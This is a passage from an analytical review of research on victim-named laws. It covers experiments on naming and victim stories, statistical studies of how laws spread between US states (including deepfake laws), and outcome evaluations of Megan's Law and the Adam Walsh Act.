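Sponsors believe that naming a bill after a victim helps it pass. The first federal law on Fanarraga's list is named after Ryan White, a boy whose school expelled him after he caught HIV from a blood transfusion. Senator Tom Harkin, who sponsored the law's renewal in 2009, told Roll Call in *Putting a Face on a Bill* (2011) that White's story "humanized AIDS in a way that was critical" to the bill's passage. In the same article, the civil liberties lawyer Harvey Silverglate complained that naming bills after victims favours legislation that nobody has thought through.

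Psychologists have a theory that might explain why both believe this. People seem willing to spend more to save a particular person than an unknown one, and *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) sets out four possible reasons. One is that people respond more to the share of a group that is in danger than to the number of lives, as *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) explains. Ten deaths in a village seem worse than ten in a large country, and an identified victim is a group of one that is entirely at risk.

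The effect of identifying a victim is hard to isolate, because identifying people usually means giving details about them. A reader who donates more to a girl with a name, an age and a photograph may be responding to the age or the photograph. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) tried to avoid this problem by identifying the victim without giving any personal details, and still reported an effect.

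Later research has found little support for the theory. Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments in 2016 and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. In the largest experiments, it was close to zero. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same experiments and adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the correlation fell to 0.002.

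Maier and colleagues also repeated the 2007 experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a catalogue of attempts to repeat psychological studies, lists theirs as a failure. The effect size, partial eta squared, was .000, with a confidence interval from .000 to .003. Partial eta squared measures the share of variation in people's answers that the experimental change accounts for, so the top of that range is 0.3%.

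This is a good reason to doubt the general claim that a name alone makes people donate more, but it is weaker evidence about laws. Most of the experiments involved asking people to donate to someone who could still be saved, whereas the person a bill is named after has usually died, and the reader is asked to approve a rule for everyone else.

### Testing the name and the story

Unlike the legislative records, an experiment can keep the bill the same and change only the victim. Socia (2022), in *Driving Public Support*, gave each of 1,000 American adults one of nine versions of a proposal for tougher penalties for using a phone while driving. In one version, the proposal followed "recent high-profile accidents". In the other eight, it followed the death of a pedestrian hit by a driver who was checking email, and it bore the victim's name. The victim was a child or an adult named Latisha,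 Trisha, DeShawn or Shawn Davis. Latisha and DeShawn were meant to suggest an African American victim, and Trisha and Shawn a White one.

Overall, naming the law raised the odds of strong support (the share of people who strongly supported it divided by the share who did not) by a factor of 1.61. Across all versions, 49.7% strongly supported the law. Together, these figures imply strong support of roughly 39% for the unnamed version and 51% for the named ones, a difference of about 12 points. Only about 111 people saw the unnamed version, so the true difference could plausibly be as small as two points or as large as 22. Naming the law also raised support for punishment by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect.

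Only three of the eight named versions drew significantly more strong support than the unnamed one: Latisha as a child, Latisha as an adult and DeShawn as a child. Socia had expected a White girl to draw the most support, and suggests that the image of the ideal victim may have shifted. That is possible, since the survey ran in August 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests. But each version had only about 111 readers, so one could miss the threshold for significance by chance. Among the named versions, only the adult Latisha and the adult Trisha differed significantly from each other. The overall effect is therefore more reliable than the ranking of names.

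Socia's design has the same problem as the research on donations. Readers of the named versions got both a name and a short, upsetting story, while other readers got neither. Socia acknowledges that the story, rather than the name, may explain the results.

Reed, Hanzelin and colleagues (2026) describe three experiments in *The power of victim narrative*, and Petrova (2026) gives the numbers in *The psychological power of naming legislation after victims*. In the first experiment, 112 students read a real proposal to restrict solitary confinement in juvenile detention, and half of them also read about Rosemary, a teenager who killed herself after six weeks in solitary. Everyone who read her story voted for the bill, compared with about three quarters of the others. In the second, 194 adults considered a bill requiring drug and alcohol monitors for people on parole. Support was nearly 80%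 when the bill was presented with a story about a teenager killed by an intoxicated driver, and about 60% without it.

The third experiment gave 365 students the name, the story, both or neither. The story raised support substantially. The name produced small increases that were not statistically significant. With groups of this size, a gap of less than about ten points is hard to tell from chance, so the name could still have an effect of a few points, but any such effect is much smaller than that of the story.

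How the story raises support is less certain. A statistical analysis of the second experiment suggested that the story did so by raising sympathy. In the third, the story again raised sympathy, but sympathy did not account for the extra support. In UTEP's press release *Why Laws Named After Tragedies Win Public Support* (2026), Reed said that "sympathy often drives approval," which is a stronger claim than the three experiments together justify.

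Part of the effect may come from people understanding the bill better. In the first experiment, some people who had not read about Rosemary voted against the bill because they thought it promoted solitary confinement, which they disliked. Nobody who read the story made that mistake. The story prevented a misunderstanding of what the law would do, which is hard to call manipulation.

Sheppard and colleagues ran an experiment in which they changed only the titles of bills. They asked 524 American adults to give each of three bills a rating out of ten. The bills dealt with police use of facial recognition, closing churches during a pandemic, and adopting children who had lost their parents to opioids. Each bill's title was either a number, its sponsors' names, an acronym or a victim's name, such as Reverend Tim's Law for the bill on churches.

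Naming a bill after a victim did not raise its ratings. Left-leaning participants gave the three bills an average rating between 6.4 and 6.6 whatever the title. Right-leaning participants gave them 6.53 with a victim's name and 6.54 with a number. The one clear difference was that right-leaning readers rated the bill on churches 8.5 when its title formed the acronym SPIRIT and 6.4 when it was called Reverend Tim's Law. Only 21 of them saw the acronym, so the size of that gap is not reliable. The gap also fits a little awkwardly with the theory that sponsors know what works, since Republicans use victims' names more than Democrats do.

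The name did improve memory for the title. After a 90-second word puzzle, 60% of those who had read about DeMarcus's Law, the bill on facial recognition, could recall its name, compared with 24% of those who had seen only a number and 77% of those who had seen an acronym. Neither names nor acronyms helped people remember what the bill would do. A memorable name could still be useful after a law passes. Socia gives the example of New Hampshire's Jessica's Law, which requires drivers to clear snow and ice off their cars. Residents are surely more likely to know it by that name than as RSA 265:79-b.

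The results of the three studies are reasonably consistent. A story about a victim persuades people, and a name without the story does little. The story may not need to be about one person. Gooch (2018), in *Ripping Yarn*, found that a story about a named person and one about an unnamed group both raised support for changing Social Security, mostly among people who shared the storyteller's party. Skurka, Niederdeppe and Winett (2020), in *There's More to the Story*, also found that stories about groups or individuals can raise support for policies. A sponsor who wanted to persuade people without building the law around one unusual case could describe more typical victims instead.

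None of this shows that stories lead to worse laws. To test that, an experiment would have to attach the same story to a well-designed bill and to a flawed one, and see whether readers still noticed the flaws. The bills in Reed's experiments were already fairly popular, and participants faced no consequences if the bills turned out badly. Participants were ordinary adults and students, whereas legislators have advisers, hearings and lobbyists. Public opinion can still influence legislators, however. Sheppard and colleagues cite a field experiment in which state legislators who received data on their constituents' opinions became more likely to vote in line with those opinions.

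Sheppard and colleagues report that in 2019 South Carolina's state senators banned themselves from naming bills after people or animals, to keep emotion out of policy. The experiments suggest that the ban will do little, because a senator can still tell the victim's story in the debate.

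## Statistical studies of how laws spread between states

The experiments test how people judge one bill in one place. But a story that moves voters in one state is often on the news in all the others, and legislators there may soon consider a similar bill. Policy diffusion is the process by which one government's choice to adopt a law affects the choices of others. American states are supposed to be "laboratories of democracy", in which one state tries a law and the good ideas spread, but that works only if legislators in other states watch what happens.

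### Four ways a law can spread

Studies of diffusion often test only whether a government is more likely to adopt a law after its neighbours have. Shipan and Volden (2008) argue in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* that this isn't enough, because governments follow their neighbours for different reasons, some of which produce better laws than others.

Shipan and Volden describe four mechanisms by which policies spread between governments. In learning, officials look at how a policy fared elsewhere and adopt it if it seems to have succeeded. In competition, they worry about losing money or people to places with different rules, as when town officials fear that a smoking ban will send diners to the next town. In imitation, they copy another government's policy to resemble that government, without asking whether the policy worked. In coercion, a higher government forces or pays a lower one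 to act, or forbids it from acting. They compare learning to seeing someone touch a hot burner and keeping your own hand away, and imitation to jumping off the garage roof because your older brother did.

Of the four ways laws spread, only learning gives much reason to expect good laws. Competition can lead governments to harm one another, imitation can produce a law that doesn't suit the place, and Shipan and Volden doubt that coerced choices are often the best ones. These are only tendencies, and a government can still get a good law by imitating one.

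Shipan and Volden's definition of learning covers the politics of a policy as well as its effects. A legislator who sees that a bill named after a dead child passed unanimously in a neighboring state has learned only about how to pass bills. For learning to improve laws, legislators must find out whether the harm fell.

### The yearly chance of adoption

The usual tool for studying diffusion is event history analysis. The researcher makes one record for each state in each year and marks it 0 if the state has not adopted the law and 1 in the year it does. After that the state drops out of the data, because it can't adopt the same law again. The model then estimates each remaining state's chance of adopting in a given year. It first adds up a score:

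score = baseline + effect of neighbours' adoptions + effect of national attention + effect of the state's own traits

A logistic function then turns the score, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1:

chance of adoption = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

In an invented example that leaves out the state's own traits, the baseline score is −3, which gives a state about a 5% chance a year of adopting the law. If half its neighbours have adopted the law, the score rises by 0.75 to −2.25 and the chance to about 10%. A national scandal then adds 2, which raises the score to −0.25 and the chance to 44%. Over three years, the chance of adoption is about one in four for a state that stays at 10% a year and about 82% for one that stays at 44%.

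The same scandal would raise the yearly chance by less in a reluctant state. If the score there started at −5, the scandal would raise it to −3, and the chance would go from about 1% to 5%.

Shipan and Volden used a model of this kind to study local rules against smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants and selling tobacco to young people in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. They measured learning by the share of the state's population that other cities' rules already covered, and competition by comparing the population of nearby cities without the rule with the city's own. They measured imitation by whether the nearest larger city had adopted the rule, and coercion by whether the state had passed its own law or barred cities from passing theirs.

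All four mechanisms affected whether cities adopted rules. In separate tests of each mechanism, an extra ten percentage points of the state's population living under similar rules raised a city's odds of adoption by 49%. A city was three times as likely to adopt rules if the nearest larger city had done so, and a state ban on local rules cut the odds by 94%.

But with all four mechanisms in the same model, the effect of the larger neighbour shrank to a roughly 60% increase in the odds of adoption. Much of what had looked like imitation was probably learning from cities across the state. Imitation also faded fastest. When Shipan and Volden used adoptions from two years earlier, the estimate for imitation fell by nearly half, while those for learning and competition fell by less than a quarter. Larger cities learned more from others than smaller cities did and were less likely to imitate.

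The measure of learning is the weak point, because the share of people living under a rule shows how much chance officials had to learn from it, but not whether they looked at the results. Shipan and Volden accept this, but defend the measure by arguing that antismoking rules had proved effective and cities rarely repealed them. Nobody can yet say the same of most technology laws. If a law's effects are unknown, a rise in adoptions after other states adopt it can't show that legislators learned it works.

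### Contagion or a common shock

Scandals cause a further problem for these models because a single scandal can affect many states at once. Suppose two neighbouring legislatures react independently to the same murder. One passes a law this year, and the other, which meets only every second year, passes its law the year after. If the model leaves out the scandal, the second state will appear to have copied the first. Shipan and Volden guard against this by giving each year its own term in the model, which accounts for whatever affected every city that year. But the term does not identify the cause, which could be a scandal, an election or a new technology.

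Boushey (2012), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and the Diffusion of Innovations*, uses the shape of the adoption curve to separate the two processes. The model comes from research on how new products spread. In simplified form, for the 50 states:

new adoptions in a year = (outside influence + contagion × states that have adopted) × (states that have not)

If outside influence is 0.3 and there is no contagion, about 15 states adopt in the first year, 10 or 11 in the second and 7 in the third. The curve of total adoptions rises steeply and then flattens. If there is only contagion, at 0.02 and starting from three states, about 3 more adopt in the first year, 5 in the second, 9 in the third and 12 in the fourth. Adoption then slows because fewer states remain, which makes the curve S-shaped. Epidemiologists make the same distinction between people who fall ill from one poisoned well and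 people who catch a disease from each other.

Boushey estimated both influences for 81 policies. Most policies spread gradually, but a significant minority broke out suddenly. Boushey expects sudden outbreaks especially when an event reveals a problem and an apparent solution at the same time, because many states then adopt the same policy by imitation. A crime whose victim's family is already campaigning for a particular bill is an example. But a steep S-curve could reflect either strong contagion or a shock that came several years after the first law.

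Laws on some subjects spread faster than others. Boushey argues that child welfare laws should spread unusually fast because voters care about them, they are simple and hardly anyone opposes them. In 2009, the political scientist Sean Nicholson-Crotty made a more general argument, linking the speed of adoption to how much attention an issue gets (its salience) and how complex it is. Legislators gain little by waiting for evidence on a simple law that the public is demanding. *Policy Diffusion Speed*, a replication using a large database of state policies, found that complexity weakens the effect of salience. But the size of this effect varied substantially among the policy collections in the database, so it does not reliably predict how fast any single law will spread.

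Makse and Volden, in *The Role of Policy Attributes in the Diffusion of Innovations* (2011), studied 27 criminal justice policies from 1973 to 2002. They found that a policy's chance of adoption depended on its advantage over what came before, its complexity and its fit with past practice. These traits also affected how much learning mattered to its spread. Boushey (2016), in *Targeted for Diffusion?*, coded newspaper coverage of 44 criminal justice policies from 1960 to 2008 to see how the public viewed the people each policy helped or burdened. States were more likely to copy policies that matched popular stereotypes about who deserves help and who deserves punishment. This fits the theory of crime control theater, since a law that protects a sympathetic victim from a hated offender matches both stereotypes. The two studies suggest that a law can spread quickly for reasons unrelated to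 whether it works, though neither shows that the laws that spread fastest were worse.

### Copied text

Another approach is to compare the wording of the laws. Jansa, Hansen and Gray (2018), in *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, collected nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014. They scored each new law by its similarity to the closest earlier one, using a technique from plagiarism detection called cosine similarity. It counts how often each word appears in two texts and compares the counts. If one bill uses "infant" twice and "hospital" once, and another uses "infant" once and "hospital" twice, the score is

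(2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √5) = 4/5 = 0.8.

The score is 1 when two bills have identical word counts and 0 when they share no words. Two bills on the same subject will share some words even if nobody copied anything, so the score can rank pairs of bills by similarity but can't prove that one came from another. Indiana's 2000 law on abandoned newborns scored 71.2 out of 100 against the 1999 Texas law. Indiana's legislators took some text directly from the Texas law, but they also lowered the age limit for the infants and protected the identity of whoever left the child.

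Jansa and colleagues expected weaker legislatures to copy more. They measured legislatures with an index of professionalism based on staff budgets, session length and legislators' pay. Their model predicts that a law in California, at the top of the index, would score about 21 points lower for copying than one in New Hampshire, at the bottom. With a different index, the gap was about 14 points. Spending on staff seemed to matter most, but that result was no longer statistically significant when they used a method with looser assumptions. The evidence is stronger for the overall link between weak legislatures and copying than for staff spending as the explanation.

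Jansa and colleagues say that the 12 policies are not a random sample. They add that diffusion research in general has a "pro-innovation" bias, because nearly all of it examines policies that spread. Research on victim-named laws has the same problem.

A Missouri bill copied from a model written by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of conservative lawmakers and companies, cited the wrong federal statute, and the governor vetoed it. One case doesn't show how often copying does harm, but Jansa and Robert Dorrell tried to measure it. According to Route Fifty's *The Problem With Copycat Legislation* (2022), they studied state laws on bullying and youth vaping and a model law on organ donor registration. They measured how much of each law came from other states and compared this with survey data on young people and with donor registrations. The more a state had copied, the less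 its law achieved, with success reduced by about 12%.

That is the most direct evidence on whether copying lowers quality, and the effect is modest. Jansa told Route Fifty that a copied policy is still better than none. Copying also may not have caused the shortfall. Legislatures that copy tend to have fewer staff, and the agencies in those states may be short of staff too, so their laws might do worse even if every word were original. On this evidence, copying a deepfake law would be a small mistake if the original was any good.

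Kristin Garrett and Joshua Jansa, writing for LSE (2015), reported that on two issues state legislators worked mostly from interest groups' model bills, not other states' laws. If so, those legislators were not learning from other states' experience. But *Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* (2022) compared over 2,400 state bills with more than 1,000 model bills and found that lawmakers more often wrote their own text or borrowed from another state. Those bills all challenged national policies, so the findings may differ because the studies covered different subjects. The second study is much larger, and two issues are too few to show what legislators usually do.

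### Laws that courts have ruled on

Legislators may not know whether another state's law worked, but they can easily find out whether a court struck it down. *Into the Words* (Hinkle, 2015) tested whether they use this information by examining state laws on six types of abortion regulation passed between 1973 and 2010. A ruling that a law was unconstitutional made other states up to 28% less likely to adopt that type of law.

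Favourable rulings had the opposite effect. Hinkle (2016), in *How states learn from the success or failure of other states' laws*, reports that after the Supreme Court upheld a type of law, the chance that another state would adopt it in a given year rose from 1.5% to 1.9%, a relative increase of 27%. The effect on wording was larger. New laws normally took about 3% of their text from an earlier law, compared with about 7% if the Supreme Court had upheld the earlier law and 21.1% if the adopting state's own federal appeals court had upheld it.

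The last number is good evidence of learning, because that court's rulings bind the adopting state, and mere imitation would not depend on which court had ruled. Copied text is therefore not proof of thoughtless lawmaking, since a legislator who borrows wording that judges have approved is also learning. The lesson is narrow, though, because a constitutional law may still be useless.

Legislators may also learn less when a law is mainly symbolic. *Substantive and Political Learning among the US States* (2022) compared state abortion laws from 1993 to 2016 and found that states learned about substance from each other only on rules for clinics and doctors, not on more symbolic laws. If the same holds elsewhere, scandal-driven laws that mainly express outrage would spread without states learning from each other's results. But abortion is an unusual subject, with two committed sides and decades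 of litigation, so the comparison with technology laws is loose.

### The spread of deepfake laws

According to Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo (2025), in *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*, California, Texas and Virginia passed the first state laws on deepfakes in 2019. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* to the present, a running tracker, counts the states with laws on two main kinds:

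| Date | States with laws on sexual deepfakes | States with laws on political deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 32 | 21 |
| July 2025 | 45 | 28 |
| January 2026 | 46 | 28 |

States adopted laws on sexual deepfakes quickly in the first half of 2025. Of the 18 states that had no such law in January, 13 (72%) had one by July, compared with 44% in the invented example. Over the same months, only 7 of the 29 states without a law on political deepfakes (24%) adopted one. Both kinds of law concern the same technology, so general alarm about AI can't explain the difference.

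Research on policy attributes suggests some reasons. Laws on sexual deepfakes protect sympathetic victims, often children, and the people they punish have no lobby. Laws on political deepfakes restrict election speech, so civil liberties groups object and satirists sue. This fits what Boushey and Nicholson-Crotty would predict, but nobody designed the comparison as a test, and the counts of 13 and 7 are small.

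The table also cannot show whether contagion or a shock drove the surge. The rise from three states in 2019 to 46 by January 2026 could be an S-curve produced by contagion from the first three, but a late shock would produce much the same curve. Sexually explicit fakes of Taylor Swift spread widely online in January 2024, and American schools were dealing with fake nudes of pupils in the same period. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo also found a surge of deepfake bills in 2024. Both contagion and a shock may have played a part.

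Published counts of these laws differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, who studied bills from 2019 to 2024, count 48 states that had "introduced or enacted" at least one deepfake bill of any kind. Ballotpedia's January 2025 count of 32 includes only states that had passed laws covering sexual material, so the two figures don't conflict. Other totals count laws rather than states, and one state can pass several. Ballotpedia reports 64 new deepfake laws between January and 10 July 2025, up from 52 by the same date in 2024.

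The figure of 46 counts states that had passed laws on AI-made child sexual abuse material, on intimate images of adults, or on both. Only 18 had passed both, so it would be wrong to say that 46 states protect adults from sexual deepfakes. The count for political deepfakes also depends on whether it includes laws that have expired or been blocked. Massachusetts passed a rule in November 2024 that expired the following February, and a federal judge has permanently blocked one of California's laws.

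Hinkle's findings can be applied to that California case. The judge first blocked most of the law in October 2024, yet seven more states had political deepfake laws by the following July. This doesn't refute Hinkle, who studied appeals courts, because this ruling came from a trial court and binds no other state. The number might also have risen further without the ruling. After the judge's final order in August 2025, the count stayed at 28 until January 2026. But the number of sexual deepfake laws barely increased in those months either, and many legislatures do not meet in the second half of the year. A decision in California's appeal would be a better test of Hinkle's findings.

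Mallinson and Jansa studied 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted, and show that key results of event history studies change depending on how far a policy has spread when the researcher does the analysis. Sexual deepfake laws have nearly finished spreading, so results about them would be fairly stable, but political deepfake laws are at an earlier stage and a study of them might give a different answer in five years.

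### Learning or copying in AI laws

Researchers have begun to study AI bills as a group, but mostly to explain how many there are. In the Brookings Institution analysis *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) studied 385 state AI bills using qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. States with many bills mostly either had young populations and leaned Democratic, or were rich and had a Democratic governor. States with few bills tended to lean Republican, or to have older and poorer populations, or to have older populations and a Republican governor.

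The study counts introduced bills, which measures legislative activity rather than the quality of the laws. Its total looks low next to Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo's 319 bills on deepfakes alone, so the two datasets probably use different rules for what to include. The pattern explains little about sexual deepfake laws, because the 46 states that have them include some that are not young, rich or Democratic. A state's wealth and party seem to matter more for broad AI regulation than for sexual deepfake laws.

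Denford and colleagues leave neighbours' adoptions out of their analysis, so it can't separate learning from copying. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo sort bills by theme, date and sponsor, which doesn't separate the two either. Goldberg (2025), in *States Legislating Against Digital Deception*, gets closer to legislators' reasoning by transcribing committee hearings on deepfakes in campaign advertisements. Lawmakers worried about election security, voters' access to true information and their own reputations. Goldberg concludes that older laws leave a gap. This is evidence that new laws are needed, but it doesn't show that legislators examined what earlier deepfake laws had achieved.

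Shipan and Volden argue in *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)* (2021) that good laws spread when states can observe one another's experiments, have time to learn from them, and have policymakers with the expertise and incentives to do so. A legislator voting on a sexual deepfake law in early 2025 had at most five years of results to study, from the first three states. Many of the other laws were about a year old. With so little time to learn, much of the 2025 surge was probably imitation or a response to shared alarm, though this is inferred from the dates rather than measured.

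A plagiarism score alone can't show whether legislators learned from other states' laws, since Hinkle's results show that they sometimes copy because they have learned. A researcher could check whether states that wrote election deepfake laws after California lost in court narrowed them to meet the judge's objections, and whether later sexual deepfake laws fixed gaps that prosecutors had found in earlier ones. Hearing transcripts would show whether anyone asked about those objections or gaps.

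Coercion may soon matter more. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. But in December President Trump signed an order that directs the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that impede American leadership in AI, and threatens to withhold federal infrastructure money from states that don't comply. The 94% drop that Shipan and Volden found came from state laws that barred cities from acting, and a president's order is weaker than a statute. But if the order deters legislatures from trying new AI laws, other states will have fewer experiments to learn from.

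## Outcome studies of victim-named laws

Every American state has some version of Megan's Law, partly because of federal pressure. In 1994 Congress told states to set up sex offender registries or risk losing criminal justice money, and in 1996 it required them to share the information with the public. Researchers have had about 25 years of results to study but still disagree about whether the law reduces sexual offending. One reason is that the name covers two policies. Registration makes people convicted of sex offences give the police their address and other details when they leave custody. Notification passes those details on to the public. Many studies treat the two as one law, although they may have opposite effects on offending.

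### Megan's Law in New Jersey

In July 1994 Jesse Timmendequas, a neighbour with two earlier convictions for sex offences, raped and murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka in Hamilton, New Jersey. The state passed its law that October. The law uses a scored assessment to sort released offenders into three tiers by their risk of reoffending. Only the police and past victims learn about offenders in the lowest tier. Schools, day care centres and summer camps also learn about those in the middle tier. The authorities inform the whole community about those in the top tier through posters, pamphlets and home visits.

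*Megan's Law* (Zgoba, Witt and colleagues, 2008) first examined arrests for sex offences from 1985 to 2005. The rate was already falling before the law, dropped in 1994, and then declined faster than before. The National Institute of Justice, which funded the work, reversed this in a summary, writing that the steepest decline came before the law. The study does not establish that the law caused the change. Crimes other than sex and drug offences showed no lasting drop until 1998, which is some evidence for an effect, but only nine of New Jersey's 21 counties followed the statewide pattern. In 1998 the state also began to keep the offenders it considered most dangerous confined after their sentences ended, about 350 men in all. The researchers could not use difference-in-differences because they had no state without the law for comparison.

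Zgoba and colleagues also followed 550 men who left prison between 1990 and 2000, for about six and a half years each. Of the men released before the law took effect, 10.0% were arrested for a new sex crime, compared with 7.6% of those released afterwards. The difference is not statistically significant, and they concluded that the law had no demonstrable effect on sexual reoffending.

The study was too small to show whether Megan's Law reduced reoffending. The rate fell from 10% (about 30 of 300 men) to 7.6% (about 19 of 250), but with numbers that small, the true change could be anything from a fall of seven percentage points to a rise of two. Even if the law did cut reoffending by a quarter, this study would probably have missed it, because a study would need about 2,200 men in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall that size. Arrests for any crime fell significantly, from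 49.7% to 41.2%, but that decline had started before the law, so it is weak evidence that the law worked.

Fifteen counties told Zgoba and colleagues that they had spent about $556,000 setting up the system and were spending almost $4 million a year on it by 2007. They employed 78 people to handle 5,873 cases, at roughly $680 a case. The researchers doubted that the growing cost was justifiable. Their doubt would be warranted if the law had no effect, but a study of this size cannot establish that.

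The sample of 550 men is better evidence about whether the law targets the right people. The law fits Megan's case closely because her killer was a convicted offender living nearby. But 48% of the men in the sample were relatives of their victims, 43% lived with them, and only 16% were strangers to them. About three quarters had no earlier arrest for a sex crime, so a registry could not have warned anyone about them. Zgoba and Mitchell (2021), in *The effectiveness of Sex Offender Registration and Notification*, cite similar findings from other states. In New York, people with no earlier sex offence accounted for 95% of sexual offence arrests. In a Massachusetts sample of 136 serious offenders, only 27% had an earlier conviction that would have put them on the state's registry before their latest crime.

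### Pooling 25 years of studies

Zgoba and Mitchell combined 18 small studies and found an average odds ratio of 0.962, which they describe as no effect. This ratio compares the odds of reoffending with and without the law. A ratio of 1 means the law made no difference, and a lower ratio means less reoffending.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.685 to 1.351, so the laws' effect could be anywhere from lowering the odds of reoffending by about a third to raising them by about a third. Of the 18 studies behind the average, seven found that the laws reduced reoffending (one of these results just missed statistical significance), five found that they increased it, and six found no clear change.

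One of the 18 studies that Zgoba and Mitchell combined, which covered 1,985 people, produced an odds ratio of 25.5, while none of the others exceeded 2. Zgoba and Mitchell noticed this and kept the study in. The same calculation on the other 17 gives an odds ratio of about 0.78, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.97, which would be a statistically significant reduction. The best-known finding that these laws have no effect therefore depends heavily on one implausible result.

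The 0.78 estimate may still be wrong. Zgoba and Mitchell did not exclude studies for weak designs, and they used raw comparisons without statistical controls because different studies control for different things. Many of the studies compare people released before a law with people released after it, during years when crime was falling anyway, which can make a law with no effect appear to work.

Eleven of the 18 studies measured reoffending by arrests, which is also a problem because one purpose of a registry is to help the police catch people who reoffend. A registry that did this well could raise the number of arrests while crime fell. An early study in Washington State compared high-risk offenders who were subject to notification with similar men released earlier. About a fifth of each group were arrested for a new sex offence, but the police arrested the men subject to notification sooner.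 Those men may have reoffended sooner, or the police may have been quicker to find them.

Zgoba and Mitchell report a total sample of 474,640 offenders, but 328,260 of these come from a single study by the law professor J.J. Prescott and the economist Jonah Rockoff, and seem to be reported offences rather than people. Prescott and Rockoff also examined a different question from the one in the other studies, and their findings are more useful than the pooled average.

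### Telling the police and telling the public

*Do Sex Offender Registries Make Us Less Safe?* (Prescott, 2012) draws on Prescott's work with Rockoff, which examined registration and notification separately. They first had to find out when each law took effect, which earlier researchers had often got wrong. Utah's registry began in 1983, for example, but other studies had dated it to 1984, 1987 or 1996. They then compared the dates with monthly police reports of sex offences in 15 states.

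Scandals made sex offender laws easier for researchers to evaluate. A law is hard to evaluate when states pass it because crime is rising, but many of these laws followed one or two notorious cases, often in another state, and federal deadlines forced the rest. Sex offence rates were falling in the 1990s, when most of the laws passed, so local crime trends had little to do with the timing.

Their method depends on the size of the registry. A new registry with nobody on it can't change the behaviour of registered offenders, because there are none. If offences fall anyway, the law must be deterring people who are not on it. If offences fall further as the registry grows, the law is probably reducing reoffending. Let R be the number of registered offenders per 10,000 residents. The estimated changes in yearly sex offences per 10,000 residents are then

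effect of registration = 0.362 − 0.098 × R

further effect of adding notification = −1.171 + 0.082 × R

The average registry in the data had about 16 offenders per 10,000 residents. At that size, registration lowers the yearly rate by about 1.2 offences, or 13% of the average of 9.17. Adding notification raises the rate by about 0.14, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. With a small registry of 4.7 offenders per 10,000, notification prevents about 0.8 offences a year, but this benefit disappears when the registry reaches about 14 per 10,000.

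Prescott and Rockoff interpret their results to mean that public notification frightens people who have never been caught, since a conviction would expose them too. But notification also makes life harder for people already on the registry. In studies that Zgoba and colleagues review, registered offenders described losing jobs, homes and relationships, and some reported threats. Someone with little left to lose may have less reason not to reoffend. These estimates suggest that notification, which was meant to reduce reoffending, increases it.

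The estimates are less certain than the equations make them look. The 13% reduction from registration narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The data cover only fifteen states, and two of them, Texas and Ohio, had both kinds of law before their data began, so they provide no evidence about deterrence. Prescott and Rockoff also found no change in the chance that a reported offence led to an arrest, although registration is supposed to work by making arrest more likely. They reply that offenders may have adjusted by committing fewer of the crimes for which the police would catch them, which is possible but also convenient for their argument.

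Another weakness of police reports is that notification might discourage people from making them. A mother whose partner has abused her child may hesitate to call the police if a public website will list his name and their shared address. Reports would then fall even if abuse did not. Victims who did report were no less willing to cooperate with the police after notification began, which is slight evidence against this explanation, but that finding doesn't cover victims who never came forward.

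As registries grew, offences against neighbours and acquaintances fell, while offences against strangers did not change. This supports the finding on registration, because it is what one would expect if the police were watching known offenders where they lived. There was no sign that offenders had switched to strangers, which some critics had feared.

Prescott and Rockoff suggest that states register most offenders and tell the public about only a few. One study in Zgoba and Mitchell's meta-analysis fits this advice. Minnesota notifies communities only about high-risk offenders, and by Zgoba and Mitchell's figures, these offenders had about 70% lower odds of arrest for a new sex crime. The study covered only 310 people, so the true reduction could be much smaller.

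The policy that did less well here is named after Megan Kanka, and the 1994 registry act is named after Jacob Wetterling, a victim in Minnesota. Both laws followed the murder or abduction of a child, and they passed within a few years of each other, so neither the name nor the scandal explains the difference in their results.

### The Adam Walsh Act's tiers

States set their own rules on whom to register and which offenders to tell the public about, and these rules varied widely. The Adam Walsh Child Protection and Safety Act of 2006 tried to standardise them. It is named after a six-year-old whose parents co-founded the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children after he was abducted and murdered. The act sorts offenders into three tiers by the crime they committed, whereas New Jersey sorts them by their assessed risk of reoffending.

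Zgoba, Miner and colleagues (2012), in *A Multi-State Recidivism Study Using Static-99R and Static-2002 Risk Scores*, tested which approach better identifies dangerous people. They used the records of 1,789 adult sex offenders released from prison in Florida, Minnesota, New Jersey and South Carolina between 1990 and 2004 to work out which tier the act would have given each of them. About 5% were arrested for another sex crime within five years, and about 10% within ten.

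The act put 69% of the released prisoners in the top tier, 29% in the middle tier and fewer than 1% in the lowest. The lowest tier covers minor offences that rarely lead to prison, so it was almost empty. The top tier was also large because it includes sexual contact with a child under 13, and nearly half of the known victims were 12 or younger. Classifying more than two thirds of released prisoners as the most dangerous gives the police little help in deciding whom to watch.

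The tiers did not predict reoffending either. In Minnesota, New Jersey and South Carolina, offenders in higher tiers were no more likely to reoffend. In Florida, the only one of the four states that the federal government had certified as complying with the act, they were less likely to. The states' existing systems predicted reoffending better, as did standard checklists that score offenders on factors such as age and criminal history. Older offenders reoffended less, whichever crime they had committed, which is a reason to doubt the value of lifetime registration.

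This study examines how the act sorts offenders, not whether it changed the number of crimes. Zgoba and colleagues do predict that the act would probably protect the public less well than the systems it was meant to replace. Prescott and Rockoff's estimates make that prediction more plausible. If publicity pushes some offenders back towards crime, a law that wrongly labels low-risk people as high-risk could lead some of them to reoffend.

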